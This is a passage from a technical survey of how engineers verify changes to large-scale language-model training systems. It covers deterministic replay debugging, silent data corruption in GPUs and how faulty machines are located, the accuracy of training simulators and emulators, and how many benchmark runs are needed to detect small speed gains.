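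For all 20 production bugs, OpGuard identified either the faulty kernel or the first operation that used its output. For the 11 bugs with reliable records, engineers had needed a median of four days to diagnose the problem by hand, compared with 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. This comparison favors OpGuard because the 5 to 30 minutes are engineers' estimates of the time to read and confirm its output, and they exclude the time to run both jobs. OpGuard slows a run by 25 to 45% in its usual mode and by 80 to 95% when it checks every operation. In open-source training software, it precisely located eight of ten bugs.

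Exact matching seems worth the trouble. When Zhou and colleagues removed the controls that keep the arithmetic in a fixed order and accepted differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard located only 7 of the 20 bugs exactly. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it located 10.

Bitwise comparison works best for changes to checkpointing and recovery. An engineer can train for 20 steps without stopping, then start a second run that trains for 10 steps, saves, reloads and trains for 10 more. If the layout is the same, the two results should match exactly. One of the 20 production bugs was a recovery bug that took engineers three days to find. Something had overwritten the optimiser's step counter, so the job went off course after resuming.

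Results are harder to compare after a change to the parallelism scheme, because splitting a calculation differently changes the order of additions. For tensor parallelism, OpGuard has a mode that keeps the job's logical layout but does the arithmetic without splitting it.

A new all-reduce algorithm changes the order of additions by design, and Zhou and colleagues advise against comparing such runs bit by bit. An engineer can still test the all-reduce on its own with small whole numbers, which computers add exactly, so every order should give the same answer. For the full training step, the engineer has to check that the results agree within a tolerance.

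### What determinism costs and buys

A program is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time it runs on the same input. Ordinary training software isn't deterministic. Some kernels add numbers in whatever order their threads finish. Libraries try several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. NCCL picks a ring or a tree depending on the state of the network, so a failed network card can change the rounding.

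*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance removed this variation from its production training. Engineers turned on every deterministic option in PyTorch and its libraries, turned off automatic kernel selection, and fixed the algorithm and number of channels for each collective. They also rewrote kernels that had no deterministic version, including some that route tokens to experts. The order of the training data is still random, but the software can reproduce it exactly.

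Step time changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%. Those figures don't include the work of rewriting the kernels. A team that only turned on the standard options might lose more speed or find that some operations still vary.

Fixed collectives also can't adapt when a link slows down. MCCL, the communication library mentioned in the previous section, is designed to do that. If rerouting changes the order of additions, a team has to choose between adapting to the network and repeating a run exactly.

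Google's engineers could resume training PaLM, a 2022 language model, from any checkpoint and get bitwise identical results. According to Zhou and colleagues, this took careful control of the entire hardware and software stack, and on a mixed cluster a single library upgrade can break this reproducibility. OpGuard fixes the random numbers, the libraries' choices and the order of additions, but does not control thread timing. If a kernel's result depends on that timing, the comparison fails, and engineers treat the failure as a bug in the kernel.

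Determinism also lets engineers check new code in a production job with little extra compute. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance sometimes goes back several steps after a restart and repeats them with the new code. The old and new loss curves must overlap exactly. If steps take 20 seconds, repeating ten of them on 9,600 GPUs uses about 530 GPU-hours, far less than a separate full-scale run.

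### When a clean small test is not enough

A change can pass all these checks on a few machines and still produce wrong results in production, partly because some bugs are rare. Suppose a race condition occurs on each rank once in a million steps. A job with 16,384 ranks will hit it about every 61 steps, or every 20 minutes if steps take 20 seconds. A test with 64 ranks will hit it about every 15,600 steps, or three and a half days. The test also has to use data that can trigger the bug. The faulty embedding kernel at ByteDance failed only with unusual patterns of tokens.

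A small test also uses different machines. At ByteDance, a failure appeared in a production run on 1,024 machines but not when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the smaller run didn't include the faulty machine that caused it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a smaller replay can speed up debugging if the fault reappears, but can't prove that there is no fault.

The faulty machine in that case had silent data corruption (SDC), in which defective hardware produces wrong results without raising an error. GPU memory has error-correcting codes, but these don't cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. A defective chip can therefore add or multiply wrongly while temperature, clock speed and error counters all look normal.

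An error from a faulty chip often looks like a software bug. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a GPU made a mistake while recording which tokens should go to which expert. The program crashed a few operations later because the sizes of two tensors no longer matched. The error message pointed to code that was correct. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in runs 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps, while runs 3 and 4 were normal. A typical software bug would have caused a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

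An engineer who has just deployed a change and sees a crash or a strange loss value can't tell from the symptom alone what caused it. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of three common symptoms over one month in ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs:

| What engineers saw | Incidents | Traced to infrastructure | Traced to user code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal memory access | 62 | 21 (34%) | 41 (66%) |
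| Job hang | 26 | 21 (81%) | 5 (19%) |
| NaN value | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) |

Infrastructure here means hardware and the software underneath the training program. NaN stands for "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Hangs came mostly from the infrastructure, and two-thirds of illegal memory accesses came from code. The four NaN incidents are too few to support any conclusion. The table gives an engineer a first guess, but blaming the new code for every illegal memory access would have been wrong a third of the time.

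### How often chips corrupt results

Nobody has published a good estimate of how common silent data corruption is. Zheng and colleagues cite two older figures, both of which count only the corruption that somebody noticed. Meta attributed about 1.4% of the interruptions in the Llama 3 405B run to silent data corruption. That is about six of the 419 interruptions in 54 days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a 64-GPU cluster would have one such interruption every six years. Google reported an event every one to two weeks on its TPU clusters.

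Reports from 2026 count defective chips but don't say how many chips were in use, so they don't give a defect rate. Zheng and colleagues had found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance by the time they submitted their paper. OpGuard's separate mode for detecting corruption during production runs found 21 defective machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks. Both groups work on the same company's clusters, so their counts may include some of the same machines.

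Next to the Meta and Google figures for corruption, Zheng and colleagues mention a much larger number, 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months. But in the original table by Wan and colleagues, 5,506 of these (90%) were hangs, 442 were drops in MFU and only 148 were NaN values. Even NaN values can come from bad data or a bug. The 148 isn't an upper limit on corruption either, because corruption that crashes the program would be counted in another category.

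Zheng and colleagues also examined 23 defective GPUs. Thirteen had disrupted training jobs, and engineers had found the other ten in offline tests with production workloads. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, another quarter in the first two months, a further 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. A cluster that was healthy when a team tested one change may therefore have a defective chip by the time the team tests the next.

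Many of these faults depended on the calculation. One GPU made mistakes in 32-bit matrix multiplication only when the inputs fell in certain ranges. When engineers repeated the work that had exposed the fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions.

This explains why standard hardware tests miss so many defective GPUs. Among the confirmed cases, the manufacturer's tools found 30% and GPU-Burn, a popular stress test, found 20%. Wan and colleagues report 70% for NVIDIA's diagnostic tool EUD. The samples probably differ, and the figures are likely too high because they leave out defective GPUs that nobody has found.

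Rare faults are very expensive to track down by rerunning the job. Zheng and colleagues estimated the computing cost as a share of a full training run:

| How often the fault visibly changes the loss | Cost of debugging |
|---|---|
| 10% of steps | 0.29% of a training run |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 290% |

In the last case, finding one bad GPU would take nearly three times as much computation as training the model.

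### Finding the faulty machine

ByteRobust uses a method called dual-phase replay to find a faulty machine without testing each one separately. A single machine usually can't hold a full copy of the model, so the system tests groups of machines. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, of which number 13 is faulty:

1. The system divides the machines into six groups of four in numerical order: 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on.
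2. It runs a reduced version of the job on each group, with fewer layers and fewer copies of the model but the same tensor and pipeline parallelism. The group with machines 12 to 15 shows the fault.
3. It forms six new groups, putting together machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six. Machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 form one of these groups.
4. It runs the reduced job again, and this time the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 shows the fault.
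5. Machine 13 is the only one in both faulty groups, so the system removes it.

The method identifies a single machine as long as the number of machines per group is no larger than the number of groups. If the 24 machines were in four groups of six, the method could not tell whether machine 13 or machine 17 was faulty.

The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and his co-authors say is usually true. If machine 20 were also faulty, the system would suspect machines 13, 14 and 20. The fault also has to appear in both phases. If a defective chip makes a mistake in only half of the replays, the chance that the mistake appears in both phases is one in four.

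ByteDance rarely needs this method, which resolved 1.23% of failures in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. ByteRobust uses it only after hardware diagnostics, a simple restart and a return to the previous code have failed. In two of these jobs, resolving a NaN value took 71 minutes on average. Leaving 9,600 GPUs idle for that long would waste about 11,400 GPU-hours.

Removing layers from the model may make a fault disappear, since many faults depend on the exact calculation. SDCHunter, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, therefore keeps the model and its pipeline and tensor parallelism unchanged. It divides the copies of the model into two sets and feeds both the same data. Because training is deterministic, the results should match exactly. SDCHunter checks this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the data) at the boundaries between pipeline stages. The comparison takes fewer than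 100 training steps and slows them by less than 4%. Engineers can then remove the suspect machines, resume training within an hour, and compare the calculations layer by layer offline to find the faulty GPU.

SDCHunter detected all the confirmed defective GPUs, but this is weak evidence that it rarely misses defects, because it seems to be the tool that found most of those GPUs in the first place. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately introduced errors, it caught 91% of them.

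Their experiments also show why such faults are hard to find with simpler tests. Moving a job from 128 to 64 GPUs changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did, so comparing losses between different scales can't separate the two effects. Closer monitoring can also hide the faults. When the team added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs produced fewer errors, apparently because the monitoring changed the timing.

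A cheaper check compares the copies of the model that a data-parallel job already has, which should be identical after each update. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes how the company periodically compares hashes of the weights across copies. During one run, its engineers identified a machine that was silently making arithmetic errors, which had pushed the size of the gradients up to about a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the numbers in those runs were smaller.

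The same check exposed software bugs. Poolside's checkpointing code had stored some optimiser settings in 64-bit precision on one copy of the model, while the others used 32 bits, and the copies slowly drifted apart. The check also revealed that parts of the optimiser were not deterministic. A mismatch can therefore come from either hardware or software, and engineers can tell which by moving the work to other machines. A problem that stays with one machine is probably a hardware fault, while one that also appears on healthy machines is probably a software bug.

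Hash checks miss errors in the gradients that a GPU computes before the all-reduce, because the all-reduce spreads those errors to every copy. In the 16-GPU example from the first section, GPU 0 has the gradients (1, 2) and GPU 8 should have (3, 4). If GPU 8 gets (3, 5) instead, the all-reduce leaves (4, 7) on both GPUs rather than (4, 6). Both copies then apply the same wrong update, and their hashes match. The check only catches mistakes in work that every copy repeats, such as the update itself. It catches less in jobs that divide the optimiser state among all the copies, because each part of the update then happens only once.

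Wang (2026) proposes a way around this in *SCOUT*, an open-source system that gives equivalent ranks in different copies the same input, has them repeat part of the calculation during the live job, and compares the results. If one rank disagrees with the majority, it is the suspect. Finding a majority takes at least three copies. Large jobs easily have that many, and the published examples that Wang lists have between 6 and 192. SCOUT also marks a checkpoint as safe only after such comparisons have found no corruption, so that a job doesn't resume from damaged weights.

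To limit overhead, SCOUT repeats only some layers at a time and works through the others later. SCOUT could therefore take a very long time to catch a chip that makes a mistake once in 100 million repetitions. A majority vote can't find an ordinary software bug, because all the ranks run the same code and make the same mistake. To find one, engineers still need a reference that doesn't contain the bug.

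### A long search for one software bug

OpenAI had to search for such a bug while training GPT-4.5, a language model released in February 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, who worked on the systems for the run, described the search in a recorded discussion that OpenAI published that April. The team was investigating several problems with different symptoms and thought they had different causes. When team members voted on the most likely explanation, the correct one got the fewest votes.

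The cause was a bug in torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding up numbers. OpenAI's program mostly used other kernels and called torch.sum only in unusual cases. The bug depended on the data and appeared rarely, sometimes as an illegal memory access. When an engineer replaced the faulty code, all the problems went away. By then, the run was about 40% complete.

A quick test of torch.sum on one GPU would probably have passed, because the function failed only on certain data. Few engineers would have thought to run such a test, since so many people use the function without trouble. The faulty embedding kernel at ByteDance was also part of PyTorch, and its bug had been there for seven years.

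## Predicting full-scale speed with simulators and emulators

Once the changed program computes the right numbers, engineers want to know how fast it will run in the production job. A test on a few machines is often a poor guide to this speed, so they also try to predict it with simulators and emulators. A simulator calculates the step time of a large job from a model of the program and the cluster, while an emulator actually runs a few of the job's ranks.

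Simulators and emulators are meant to replace expensive measurements. *Charon* (2026), a paper on ByteDance's simulator of that name, estimates that measuring a single training recipe on a large cluster can take hundreds of GPU-hours, because the job has to start and warm up several times. Trying just four sizes for each kind of parallelism could take close to a million GPU-hours.

### From a training recipe to a step time

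The simplest prediction takes a few divisions. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantora*, give the formula of the roofline model:

time = max(operations / arithmetic rate, memory traffic / memory bandwidth, data sent / network bandwidth)

If each accelerator needs 10 seconds for its arithmetic at peak speed, 3 seconds for its memory traffic and 4 seconds for its communication, the roofline model predicts a step of 10 seconds. The real step takes longer, because kernels don't reach the peak rate and some communication has nothing to overlap with. The model also predicts the same time whether a kernel is good or bad, and whether the accelerators communicate in a ring or a tree, so it can't help an engineer choose between these options.

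A simulator splits the step into separate operations and works out when each one starts and ends. It needs:

1. an execution graph, which lists every computation and communication and shows which must wait for which;
2. a time for each computation;
3. a time for each communication, from a model of the network;
4. a schedule that puts these together and allows for overlap.

For example, suppose a rank still has two layers to process in the backward pass. Each layer takes 4 milliseconds to compute, and exchanging its gradients takes 3. The first exchange runs from 4 to 7 milliseconds, while the rank computes the second layer. The second exchange runs from 8 to 11. The rank therefore finishes after 11 milliseconds, although the four operations add up to 14. If an engineer doubles the speed of the exchanges, the rank finishes only 1.5 milliseconds earlier, because the first exchange already ran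 entirely during computation.

**Execution graph.** Alibaba's simulator, *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gets the list of operations from a modified training framework on a single machine. The framework receives the settings for the full cluster and skips all communication. The list doesn't show which operations have to wait for others, so the team added rules for this and checked them against recordings from a 1,024-GPU cluster. Charon uses PyTorch's compiler tools to extract the forward and backward passes from the model's PyTorch code, then rewrites the graph to fit the parallelism scheme. For tensor parallelism, it shrinks the matrices and inserts the collectives. Where all layers are the same, it simulates only one.

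**Computation.** One GPU is enough to time a kernel, as long as the matrices have the same shapes as in the large job. Charon stores these measurements in a database and uses a small machine-learning model to estimate times for shapes that aren't in it. If there are no data for that kind of kernel, Charon falls back on the roofline formula, which can be much less accurate. For FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel, the formula was off by 32% on average, and the learned model by 2%.

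**Network.** SimAI uses parts of NCCL to break each collective into transfers between pairs of GPUs, then simulates the individual packets, which is slow. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier tools could need a whole day to simulate one GPT-3 step on 128 GPUs, which takes two seconds on real hardware. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (Long, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the time for a similar 128-GPU simulation from 9 hours to 5 minutes. Charon skips packet simulation and calculates how long each transfer takes from the measured delay and bandwidth of the links.

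A computation and a transfer that run at the same time slow each other down. To account for this, Charon multiplies the duration of the overlapping parts by slowdown factors that engineers measure on the target cluster.

### How close the simulators come

Wang and colleagues report that SimAI's predictions differ from real results by 1.9% on average. *Charon* reports errors of at most 5.35% overall and under 3.74% for training on large clusters, the largest with nearly 10,000 GPUs. The real measurements came from several of ByteDance's own profiling experiments. Gui, Gao and colleagues report the largest of these tests in *Accelerating Design Space Exploration for LLM Training Systems with Multi-experiment Parallel Simulation* (2025). They report that Multiverse, a simulator that itself runs on GPUs, differs from real training by less than 3.0% on clusters of up to 54,000 GPUs.

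A small error in the total can hide larger errors in the parts. *Charon* includes a table that gives a breakdown for an 8-billion-parameter model with eight-way tensor parallelism and adds up the forward and backward times.

| Operation | Measured (ms) | Simulated (ms) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 32.1 | 32.1 | −0.1% |
| Feed-forward layers | 46.9 | 44.9 | −4.2% |
| Other computation | 12.6 | 12.4 | −1.1% |
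| All-gather | 26.3 | 26.0 | −1.3% |
| Reduce-scatter | 28.4 | 26.0 | −8.5% |
| Sum | 146.3 | 141.4 | −3.3% |

Charon predicts the same time for the all-gather and the reduce-scatter, presumably because they move the same amount of data. The real reduce-scatter also adds numbers and takes 8% longer than the all-gather. An engineer who found a faster way to do those additions would see no gain in the simulation.

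### Running a few real ranks against recorded ones

PrismLLM, the emulator built by Xi and colleagues, keeps the real program. Engineers usually want to watch only a few ranks, perhaps eight, and need the others only to communicate at the right moments. But PrismLLM first has to learn what those others would do, and when, without the full cluster. It works in four steps:

1. *Run the ranks in turn.* PrismLLM loads as many ranks as it has GPUs and runs the original program until a rank reaches a collective whose other members aren't loaded. It saves that rank's state and loads another. Once all the members have supplied their data, ordinary processors carry out the collective and the ranks continue. The result is an execution graph for the whole job, but without usable times because of all the swapping.
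2. *Time the ranks slice by slice.* Ranks 0 to 7 run the real program on one node, while a second node stands in for the ranks they communicate with. Ranks 8 to 15 follow, and so on until every rank has run for real once.
3. *Line up the slices.* Each slice has its own timeline. Suppose ranks 8 to 15 appear to receive data at 2.6 seconds that ranks 0 to 7 sent only at 3.0. PrismLLM moves the receipt, and everything that depends on it, to after the sending. In one test, the predicted step was 5.13 seconds without this correction and 5.7 with it.
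4. *Run the ranks of interest.* The chosen ranks run the real program again. The imitated ranks wait for as long as their recorded computations took, then exchange real data with the chosen ones.

The first step can be slow because swapping the contents of one 80-gigabyte GPU can take more than two minutes. The saved states of a 128-GPU job also fill about 10 terabytes. Engineers can avoid the swapping by supplying the communicated data themselves, for instance from an earlier run. Each rank can then run without waiting for the others, so four GPUs can work through 1,024 ranks in 256 rounds. If the job has 16 identical copies of the model, 16 rounds are enough. The supplied data must be plausible because, for example, a token number outside the model's vocabulary would crash the program.

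In the last step, PrismLLM leaves out most of the imitated ranks. In a ring all-reduce, a rank exchanges data only with its neighbours, so PrismLLM needs only the imitated ranks next to the real ones. For example, if the sum over all ranks should be 100 and the two real ranks contribute 3 and 4, the imitated neighbour sends 93 and the real ranks add their own numbers to get 100. In a job with 2,000 imitated ranks, this kind of pruning reduced the number of communication groups from 8,617 to 82.

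Xi and colleagues compared PrismLLM with real runs on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs. At each size they used three mixture-of-experts models, with 235 billion to 1.01 trillion parameters, and two parallelism schemes per model, for a total of 18 comparisons. The average error in step time was 0.58% and the largest was 1.98%. Peak memory was within 0.01% of the real value, and PrismLLM ran out of memory in the same cases as the real runs.

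The PrismLLM paper states that the system can emulate 8,192 GPUs with fewer than 1% of that number. The researchers' cluster had only 2,048 GPUs, so they could not compare the emulation with a real run of that size, and its accuracy at 8,192 GPUs is unknown. The percentage is also doubtful, because the emulation used 32 nodes of eight GPUs, or 256 GPUs, which is 3.1% of 8,192. The paper gives less than 0.4%, apparently from dividing 32 nodes by 8,192 GPUs. A separate test used 16 GPUs, or 0.2%, but it only started the 8,192 ranks and had them wait for one another once.

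The 8,192-GPU emulation took less than 80 minutes and used at most about 340 GPU-hours. A real cluster of that size uses 340 GPU-hours in two and a half minutes, which may not be long enough to start the job. So PrismLLM probably saves some computing time, but the bigger benefit is that the team doesn't have to use the production cluster.

### What happens when other people test the tools

Phantora, built mainly at Duke University and Meta, combines the two approaches. It runs the real training framework in containers (isolated software environments), each standing in for a server. The first time the program launches a particular kernel, Phantora times it on its single GPU, and it reuses that time for later launches. When the program starts a collective, a network simulator calculates how long it should take. Phantora then moves that rank's clock forward. In the final version of the paper,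 Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report accuracy comparable to other simulators on a small cluster of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and results that match published figures for TorchTitan, a PyTorch training framework, on large clusters.

Xi and colleagues got worse results when they tried Phantora on a 4-billion-parameter model with 32 GPUs. Its error was 12% in typical cases and rose to 64% with short texts. Short texts give the GPUs little to compute, so the time the CPUs take to run the Python code matters more, and Xi and colleagues found that Phantora left this time out. Qin and colleagues describe a way to count it, so the result may depend on the version or settings. Xi and colleagues couldn't test Phantora on their large models because they found it didn't support pipeline parallelism or mixture-of-experts models.

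SimAI did even worse in their tests. Its predictions for mixture-of-experts models were on average 77% too low, whereas its own developers report a deviation of 1.9%. It left out the idle time in the pipeline and the work of routing tokens to experts. The difference in models is a more likely explanation for the gap than unfamiliarity with the tool, since both teams work at Alibaba and share two authors. Wang and colleagues wrote that more than 94% of the language models on their clusters were variants of GPT-3 or Llama, which at the time were not mixture-of-experts models. A simulator that is accurate for the models its developers had in mind can therefore be badly wrong about newer ones.

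Since each team picks its own models and hardware, the published errors aren't comparable. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LM-SimBench*, tried to fix this with a common set of measurements. They recorded 348 training configurations of 23 model set-ups on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, including the times of individual operations. So far they have used the data to test only two simulators, neither described above: Calculon, which relies on formulas, and vTrain, which relies on measured kernel times.

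On six configurations of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, Calculon's average error was 8.9% and vTrain's was 1.9%. Both correctly identified the fastest configuration and the top three. vTrain needed measurements from ten other configurations to reach this accuracy. In a related test on eight configurations, its error was 2.1% with ten varied calibration runs and 11.8% with six that covered a narrower range of parallelism schemes.

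The errors were largest in communication. vTrain's estimate of the communication time that doesn't overlap with computation had an error of 136%. Dong and colleagues divide by the average of the predicted and measured values, so the two differed by a factor of about five. The estimate was off by 8.7 seconds on average, while the predicted step time was off by 0.2 seconds on steps of roughly 11 seconds. The two averages may not cover exactly the same configurations, but the gap is so large that an accurate step time from vTrain doesn't mean its communication estimate is accurate, so vTrain is unreliable for testing a new all-reduce.

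For a larger model, with 32 billion parameters on 32 accelerators, Calculon predicted a step of 74 seconds, but the real step took 112. This may be partly because Calculon didn't support the model's type of attention, so the researchers had to substitute another.

The table puts the results side by side.

| Tool | Largest real cluster in its developers' tests | Error its developers report | Error in tests by others |
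|---|---|---|---|
| SimAI | 1,024 GPUs (order of operations) | 1.9% on average | 77% on average (Xi and colleagues) |
| Charon | nearly 10,000 GPUs | under 3.74% on large clusters | no test found |
| Multiverse | up to 54,000 GPUs | under 3.0% | no test found |
| PrismLLM | 2,048 GPUs | 0.58% on average | no test found |
| Phantora | small H200 cluster, plus published figures for larger ones | comparable to other simulators | 12 to 64% (Xi and colleagues) |

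### When an error changes the choice

Most engineers use a simulator to choose between recipes, so the size of its error matters less than whether the error is the same for both. Suppose recipe A takes 10.0 seconds per step and recipe B takes 10.2, which makes B 2% slower. A simulator with an error of up to 4% will still rank them correctly if its percentage error is the same for both, but it may show B as faster if the errors differ.

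If the simulator overestimates both by 4%, it predicts 10.40 seconds for A and 10.61 for B. A is still about 2% faster, so the engineer makes the right choice.

Suppose recipe A takes 10.00 seconds and recipe B takes 10.20. If a simulator overestimates A by 4% and B by 1%, it predicts 10.40 seconds for A and 10.30 for B, so the engineer picks B, the slower recipe. If its errors can reach 4% in either direction, the worst case is that it overestimates A by 4% and underestimates B by 4%, which makes B look 6% faster.

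The ranking is wrong whenever the simulator overestimates A by at least about two percentage points more than B. If the two errors were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −4% and +4%, this would happen about 28% of the time.

In practice, errors are neither fully shared nor independent. Xi and colleagues measured five recipes and emulated each with PrismLLM:

| Recipe | Measured step (s) | Emulated step (s) | Error |
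|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.62 | 5.70 | +1.5% |
| Pipeline transfers not overlapped | 5.71 | 5.82 | +2.0% |
| Activations recomputed to save memory | 7.07 | 7.21 | +1.8% |
| FlashAttention off | 7.74 | 7.70 | −0.5% |
| Optimiser moved to ordinary memory | 11.98 | 11.61 | −3.0% |

The baseline and the recipe without overlapped transfers differ in one setting, and PrismLLM's prediction errors for the two are similar. Turning off the overlap actually slows training by 1.5%, and PrismLLM predicts 2.0%. The prediction overstates the slowdown by a third but is close enough to make the right decision.

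Moving the optimiser to ordinary memory changes the job much more, and PrismLLM's error goes from +1.5% to −3.0%. This recipe is so slow that the error would not lead anyone to choose it. But if a recipe with the same error were actually 3% slower than the baseline, PrismLLM would rank it as faster. The average error of 0.58% does not reflect this risk, because it comes from a different set of recipes.

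A simulator can also leave the fastest configuration out of its ranking if it overestimates memory use. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Calculon rejected 7 of 20 configurations because it wrongly predicted that they wouldn't fit in memory.

A simulator is therefore safer for drawing up a shortlist of recipes than for choosing the best one. An engineer can then measure the shortlisted recipes on real machines. If the simulator's errors are similar for all of them, it is probably good enough to compare small variations of the same recipe.

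### What the predictions leave out

A simulator includes only the effects that someone has modelled. *Charon* attributes its remaining errors to irregular network delays, intermittent congestion, and kernels whose speed depends on the data, and argues that these effects are too small to make its predictions unreliable. That may be true of the ByteDance clusters used in its tests, but a simulator without these effects would probably have been far too optimistic on the clusters where Gopalan and Ali lost half of the expected throughput at 64 nodes.

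PrismLLM captures more because it runs its chosen ranks on real hardware, but it uses only a few machines. It assumes that all nodes in the imitated cluster are alike, so its prediction won't account for a failing link or an overheating GPU on one of the missing nodes. It also misses congestion in the upper layers of the network.

Xi and colleagues answer with a case in which PrismLLM found an overheating GPU. Heat had reduced the GPU's clock speed to 900 megahertz and lengthened the whole job's step time from 5.63 to 6.38 seconds. Small health checks missed the problem because they didn't load the machine heavily enough. The team then ran the emulated production job on pairs of machines, and the step time rose from 5.70 to 6.40 seconds on the pair with the faulty GPU. This method is useful for checking a cluster before a launch, but it requires running the emulation on every machine. An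 engineer who emulates a change on two healthy nodes still gets a prediction for a healthy cluster.

Imitating too many ranks on one node can also distort the result. With 128 ranks, a 32-gigabyte all-reduce took 267 milliseconds in PrismLLM and 178 milliseconds on real machines, an error of 51%. Xi and colleagues attribute the error to overloaded hardware on the node hosting the imitated ranks and recommend spreading them over more nodes.

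Simulators and emulators also have trouble with behaviour that depends on the data. Phantora doesn't compute real values, so it can't follow a program whose next operation depends on its results. In mixture-of-experts models, the load on the experts is especially uneven early in training. At Alibaba, this imbalance lengthened steps by more than 5% and changed memory use by up to 20 gigabytes. PrismLLM lets engineers replace the router with an artificial one that reproduces imbalances from production. But PrismLLM also assumes that each step is much like the last, so it can't show how a job behaves when the work varies between steps.

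PrismLLM can't predict speed on hardware that doesn't exist yet, because the program has to run on the target GPU. SimAI converts kernel times from existing GPUs to other types, and Charon can apply the roofline formula to a new chip's specifications, but nobody can check either prediction until the chip arrives. Even real measurements don't transfer perfectly between chips. Dong and colleagues ran the same configurations of two small models on Ascend accelerators and NVIDIA V100 GPUs. For one model, the same configuration was fastest on both chips. For the other, the configuration that was fastest on Ascend ran 6.9% slower on the V100 than the best one there. The top three on Ascend included the V100's fastest for both models.

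An advantage of prediction over a real test is that engineers can evaluate a change before implementing it. With PrismLLM, an engineer can insert a dummy kernel that keeps the GPU busy for as long as the improved kernel is expected to take. If the training step hardly gets shorter, the real kernel isn't worth writing.

### Keeping the tools up to date

Training software changes constantly, and a simulator that contains its own version of that software has to change with it. Qin and colleagues criticise SimAI for this. Given the same settings for Llama 2 7B, SimAI produced a model whose size differed by 7.4% from the one built by Megatron, the framework it imitates. They add that simulators based on recordings of real jobs have a similar problem, because they have to reproduce the framework's scheduling decisions to predict a recipe that nobody has recorded.

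Wang and colleagues defend their design by arguing that recordings need a real cluster and apply only to the model and scale they came from. They also argue that building simulation into the frameworks would require extensive changes to monitoring tools and data pipelines. Charon reduces the work by reading PyTorch models directly, but its developers still have to describe each new optimisation as a change to the graph and take new measurements for each type of GPU.

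Phantora and PrismLLM run the framework's own code, so most changes to the framework need no extra work. If an engineer changes only a kernel, PrismLLM can keep its execution graph and repeat just the timing. A new parallelism scheme requires a new graph. But both tools modify the layers beneath the framework. Phantora replaces the CUDA runtime (NVIDIA's interface to the GPU) and NCCL with its own versions, and PrismLLM changes how NCCL sends data. This is a serious limitation for a team that wants to test a new communication library, because Phantora would never run the library and PrismLLM would need the team to make the same changes to it first.

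## Measuring parallelism and communication changes on real clusters

A simulator can narrow the choice to a few recipes, but its errors are often larger than the gain an engineer hopes for, so the engineer still has to run the old and new versions on real accelerators and compare their step times. Step times vary even when nobody changes anything, which makes a gain of 1 or 2% hard to tell from chance.

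### Setting up a fair comparison

Both versions should train the same model on the same data in the same order. A batch with a few long texts needs more attention computation than one with many short texts, so different data can cause a speed difference unrelated to the software. The engineer should also keep the machine settings constant. *Guard* (Liu, Patni et al., 2026), a paper on slow nodes in an Amazon cluster, reports that poor CPU settings can reduce training throughput by up to 15%. Training ran faster and more steadily with a fixed CPU frequency than with a varying one.

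The engineer should discard the first steps of each run. Early steps can be slow because the job is still opening connections and trying out kernels. They can also be too fast because the GPUs are still cool. Liu and colleagues describe one GPU that ran at 1.93 gigahertz at 50°C and another that ran at only 1.38 gigahertz at 77°C.

Runs of the old and new versions should be interleaved on the same nodes, since heat alone can make a morning run and an afternoon run differ by 1 or 2%. A good order is old, new, new, old. Suppose the cluster is heating up and each run's steps take 0.1 seconds longer than the previous run's. In this order, the heating adds an average of 0.15 seconds per step to both versions, so the comparison is fair. In the order old, new, old, new, the new version would look 0.1 seconds per step slower.

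The engineer should then repeat the comparison on other nodes. If one node in the first set has a weak network link, a change that reduces traffic between nodes will look more useful there than it would elsewhere.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the average step time from one run to the next, δ the true gain, both in percent, and n the number of runs of each version. An engineer can estimate σ by running the old version several times. The difference between the two versions' averages then has a standard error of

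σ × √(2/n)

To keep false alarms at 5%, the engineer accepts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ must equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting a gain of 1% with noise of 1% takes 16 runs of each version. If each run takes half an hour on 1,024 GPUs, the 32 runs use 16,384 GPU-hours. With noise of 3%, detecting the same gain takes about 141 runs of each version.

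| True gain | Runs per version, 1% noise | GPU-hours in total | Runs per version, 3% noise | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63 | 65,000 | 565 | 579,000 |
| 1% | 16 | 16,000 | 141 | 145,000 |
| 3% | 2 | 2,000 | 16 | 16,000 |

The formula is too optimistic when n is very small, because two or three runs don't give a reliable estimate of the noise.

Whether such a test is worthwhile depends on the size of the production job. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million GPU-hours of training, so a 1% gain would have saved about 308,000 GPU-hours. A test that takes 16,000 GPU-hours would use about 5% of that saving, but one that takes 145,000 would use nearly half, and the change might not work.

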